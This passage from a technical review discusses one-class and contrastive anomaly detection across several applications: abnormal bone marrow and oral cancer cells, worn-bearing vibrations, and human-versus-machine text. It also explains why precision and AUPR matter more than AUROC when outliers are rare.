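Among the methods that need no cell labels, the slide-label classifier performed best at abnormal-cell rates of 9% and 5%, and Deep SVDD did at 1% and below. The evidence for Deep SVDD comes from the results at 1% and 0.5%. At the two lowest rates, the test has only four or two abnormal cells, and the methods differ little compared with the variation between draws.

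Chatterjee and colleagues explain why the best method changed by pointing to the quality of the slide labels. At a witness rate of 1%, only 90 of the roughly 9,270 cells labelled abnormal are abnormal, so 99% of those labels are wrong. Deep SVDD doesn't use those labels, and its training data were the same at every witness rate. As expected, it found between 12% and 18% of the abnormal cells each time, so its rise to first place came from the slide-label classifier getting worse.

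The explanation is convincing for Deep SVDD but does not extend to one-class training in general, because DROC trained on the same normal cells and did no better than chance. At 9% and 5%, it found only about 60% as many abnormal cells as a random choice would. Chatterjee and colleagues still call DROC competitive when abnormal cells are extremely rare. Only the last row could support this. There, DROC found two abnormal cells over all ten draws, and the reported standard deviation implies that both came from a single draw.

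### Why DROC failed on these cells

Chatterjee and colleagues suspect the augmentations, since training on distorted copies may not help to separate real abnormal cells if the copies are too extreme or do not resemble those cells. This is plausible, but they did not test other augmentations on the same cells, and other parts of their set-up could also be the cause.

Cropping and colour changes, for instance, are used both as view augmentations and to make the distorted copies. The view augmentations train the encoder to ignore changes in framing or colour, while the distorted copies train it to treat similar changes as differences. The stretched copies may also cause problems, since a slightly deformed lymphocyte can still look like a lymphocyte.

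The temperature is another possible explanation. Chatterjee and colleagues set it to 2, while Sohn and colleagues used 0.2. At 0.2, a negative that points in the same direction as x has e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times the weight of one that points the opposite way. At 2, it has only 2.7 times the weight, so training pushes all negatives away almost equally, however similar they are to x, and does little to make the network learn fine differences between cells. Running the same experiment at the original temperature and without the plain contrastive term would show how much these changes matter.

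Slide labels may also be more useful at low witness rates than the comparison suggests. Acerbis, Chatterjee and colleagues (2025), partly the same research group, developed SLAM-AGS, a pretraining method that uses these labels. In tests on bone marrow cells at witness rates down to 0.5%, it placed more abnormal cells in the top 400 than other pretraining methods did, with the largest gains at low rates.

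### Two experts and four cancer slides

The second dataset comes from real patients. Chatterjee and colleagues trained the one-class methods on about 640,000 cells from the mouths of ten healthy people and tested them on new slides, including four from patients with oral cancer. Because the individual cells were unlabelled, a cytologist and a cytotechnologist looked at each method's 100 most suspicious cells per slide, in shuffled order, and marked those that looked malignant.

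| Method | Marked by the cytologist | Marked by the cytotechnologist |
|---|---|---|
| Slide labels | 40 | 150 |
| Deep SVDD | 31 | 137 |
| DROC | 29 | 102 |
| ItS2CLR | 9 | 78 |

These are totals over the four cancer slides. Chatterjee and colleagues write that Deep SVDD had the highest counts on average, but in their reported numbers the slide-label classifier has the highest total by both experts' marks. Its lead comes from one slide, and Deep SVDD is ahead on the other three combined if only the cytotechnologist's marks are counted. The witness rates of these slides are unknown. If they are several per cent, the bone marrow results would also predict a lead for the slide-label classifier.

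DROC looks better here than on bone marrow. On the last two slides, the cytologist marked 27 of DROC's cells and 13 of Deep SVDD's. The improvement could be due to DROC's training set, which had about 70 times as many cells as before, or to Chatterjee and colleagues dropping the uneven stretching from its augmentations.

But the marks are a weak substitute for labels. On one slide, the cytotechnologist marked 93 of the slide-label classifier's 100 cells and the cytologist only 25, a larger gap than most between methods. The experts also found worrying cells on healthy slides, often because of inflammation or damage. The published counts cover only the cancer slides, so they do not show how many false alarms each method would cause in healthy people.

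### Why most alarms are false

Even a much better detector would show an expert mostly normal cells. Suppose 100 of the 10,000 cells in a sample are malignant, and a detector catches 95% of them but wrongly flags 5% of the normal cells. It raises 95 correct alarms and 495 false ones, so only 16% of its alarms are right.

This share is the detector's precision. If π is the share of malignant cells, t the share of them that the detector catches and f the share of normal cells it flags, then

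$$\text{precision}=\frac{\pi t}{\pi t+(1-\pi)f}.$$

With t = 95% and f = 5%, precision depends entirely on how rare the malignant cells are.

| Malignant cells among 10,000 | Alarms | Correct alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 5,000 | 4,750 | 95% |
| 1,000 | 1,400 | 950 | 68% |
| 100 | 590 | 95 | 16% |
| 10 | 509 | 9.5 | 1.9% |
| 1 | 501 | 0.95 | 0.2% |

The AUROC is the same in every row because it does not depend on how many cells of each kind there are. If the scores of both kinds follow bell curves of equal width, this detector has an AUROC of 99%. With 100 malignant cells, it would have to flag less than 1% of the normal cells, while still catching 95% of the malignant ones, for half of the cells it flags to be malignant.

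A precision–recall curve shows this problem by plotting precision against recall, the share of outliers that the detector catches, as the threshold changes. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015) recommend it in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* for data in which one class is much rarer than the other. If the scores are random, the area under this curve (AUPR) roughly equals the share of outliers in the test set. An AUPR of 30% is therefore worse than chance on a balanced test set but far better than chance when 1% of the examples are outliers.

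*The Relationship Between Precision-Recall and ROC Curves* proves that one detector's ROC curve lies above another's everywhere if and only if its precision–recall curve does too. The areas under the ROC and precision–recall curves can therefore rank two detectors differently only if the detectors' curves cross. The AUPR's main advantage is that it shows how useful the better detector would be in practice.

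Counting the abnormal cells in the top 400 has a similar purpose, with the expert's workload fixed. At a witness rate of 1%, an expert who checked Deep SVDD's 400 cells would see about five abnormal ones, a precision of 1.3%. A real slide would probably be harder, because 400 cells are about one in 20 of the pool in the bone marrow test but would be one in 250 on a slide with 100,000 cells.

### Vibrations from a worn bearing

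Outliers are also scarce in factories, because machines seldom fail and engineers cannot safely run them until they do. In *Self-Supervised CNN–Transformer Anomaly Detection for Bearing Health Monitoring*, Zaidi, Shenfield and colleagues (2026) applied the two-stage approach to bearings, which let a shaft turn smoothly. They cut 120 recordings of healthy bearings and 460 of damaged ones into overlapping 16-millisecond windows.

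Cropping and colour jitter have no direct equivalent in a vibration signal. Zaidi and colleagues instead form a positive pair from two different windows of the same healthy recording, assuming that the bearing's condition does not change between them. They add a little noise to each window and slightly change its amplitude and timing. Windows from elsewhere in the batch serve as negatives. The method uses no distribution augmentation, so no training data serves as a proxy for faults.

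A second loss trains the network to reconstruct each window from its features. After training, Zaidi and colleagues discard the projection head and the decoder and fit an isolation forest to the features of healthy windows. This one-class classifier repeatedly splits the data at random and flags points that are isolated after only a few splits.

| Features | Scorer | AUROC (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Handcrafted statistics | One-class support vector machine | 73.4 |
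| Autoencoder | Reconstruction error | 42.9 |
| Deep SVDD | Distance from the centre | 65.4 |
| Reconstruction only | Isolation forest | 61.5 |
| Contrastive only | Isolation forest | 81.6 |
| Contrastive only | Distance scaled by variance | 49.7 |
| Contrastive and reconstruction | Isolation forest | 87.8 |
| Contrastive and reconstruction | Distance scaled by variance | 56.4 |

Contrastive training clearly beats Deep SVDD here, the opposite of the bone marrow result. The choice of scorer matters even more. With the same contrastive features, the isolation forest reaches 81.6%, while the distance-based score is no better than chance.

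Zaidi and colleagues conclude that healthy features do not follow a simple Gaussian distribution. They may be right, but their distance uses only the variance of each feature and ignores correlations between features. Suppose two features each have a variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.95. A fault at (1, −1) then has a squared distance of only 2 by their formula, well within the normal range. The full Mahalanobis distance gives a squared distance of 40, because healthy windows vary little in that direction. Ruling out a Gaussian would require a test with the full covariance matrix.

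The features contain more information about faults than either scorer uses. A linear classifier trained on the contrastive features with labelled faults reached an AUROC of 97.8%, although the encoder's training data contained no faults.

The results on real data also show that AUPR depends on how common faults are. Faulty recordings make up 79% of the dataset, so the best detector's AUPR of 95.8% is less impressive than it looks. Zaidi and colleagues then removed faulty windows until only 5% remained and tested the detector trained with the contrastive loss alone. Its AUROC stayed between 77% and 84%, but its AUPR was only 20% to 29%.

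The detector's threshold accepts about 95% of healthy windows, and it caught 30% of the faulty ones in the full test. Among 1,000 windows with 50 faults, it would raise about 15 correct alarms and 48 false ones. A new window starts every eight milliseconds, so a healthy machine would set off about six false alarms per second. A usable monitor would have to combine many windows before raising an alert. All the recordings were also made at one speed and one load, so the results don't show whether a change of speed would look like a fault.

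### Human writing as the outlier

For text, the closest counterpart to the two-stage approach uses an existing language model as its first stage. *TAD-Bench* (Cao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares combinations of ready-made text features and separate anomaly detectors on tasks such as finding spam and offensive language.

Zeng, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Human Texts Are Outliers*, combine contrastive and one-class training differently. To tell human writing from machine writing, they treat machine texts as the normal class. They argue that texts from language models resemble each other, while people write in too many ways for any training set to represent. An ordinary classifier may therefore learn only the kinds of human writing it has seen.

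Their detector starts from RoBERTa, a pretrained language model, and trains it on the sum of two losses:

$$\mathcal{L}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\|\phi(x_i)-c\|^2+\mathcal{L}_{\text{contrastive}}.$$

The first term, taken from Deep SVDD, pulls only the N machine texts toward a fixed centre c. The contrastive term uses labels for both kinds of text to push human and machine writing apart. The method classifies a text far from the centre as human.

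Unlike the two-stage approach, the method trains the features and the one-class boundary together and learns from labelled outliers, since its training data include human texts. The contrastive term also counteracts collapse.

On DeepFake, a dataset with texts from 27 language models and many human sources, using both losses gives an AUROC of 98.3%, compared with 93.7% for the one-class loss alone and 88.6% for the contrastive loss alone. Zeng and colleagues also tested the one-class loss alone with human texts as normal and machine texts as outliers, the reverse of their usual setup, and the AUROC fell to 69.6%. This supports their claim that machine writing is more compact than human writing, at least for the models in this dataset.

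The new method's advantage over DeTeCtive, a contrastive detector, is largest on unfamiliar material. It scores 97.9% on subject areas absent from training, compared with 76.5% for DeTeCtive, and 93.4% on text from unfamiliar language models, compared with 84.3%. The newest model in the tests was GPT-4o, which is now several generations old. The method could work less well if newer models write in more varied ways.

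Results on RAID, a dataset that includes paraphrased and misspelled texts, again show why AUROC is not enough. The detector has an AUROC of 94.7% and an AUPR of 73.0%, while a variant with a different one-class loss has an AUROC of 93.6% and an AUPR of 99.7%. The variant is probably not much better. Both have an accuracy of almost 99%, but their F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, are 70.0% and 99.4%. Such different F1 scores are possible on the same test set only if the rare class counts as positive for one detector and the common class for the other. An AUPR is hard to interpret unless the paper states which class is positive and how common it is.
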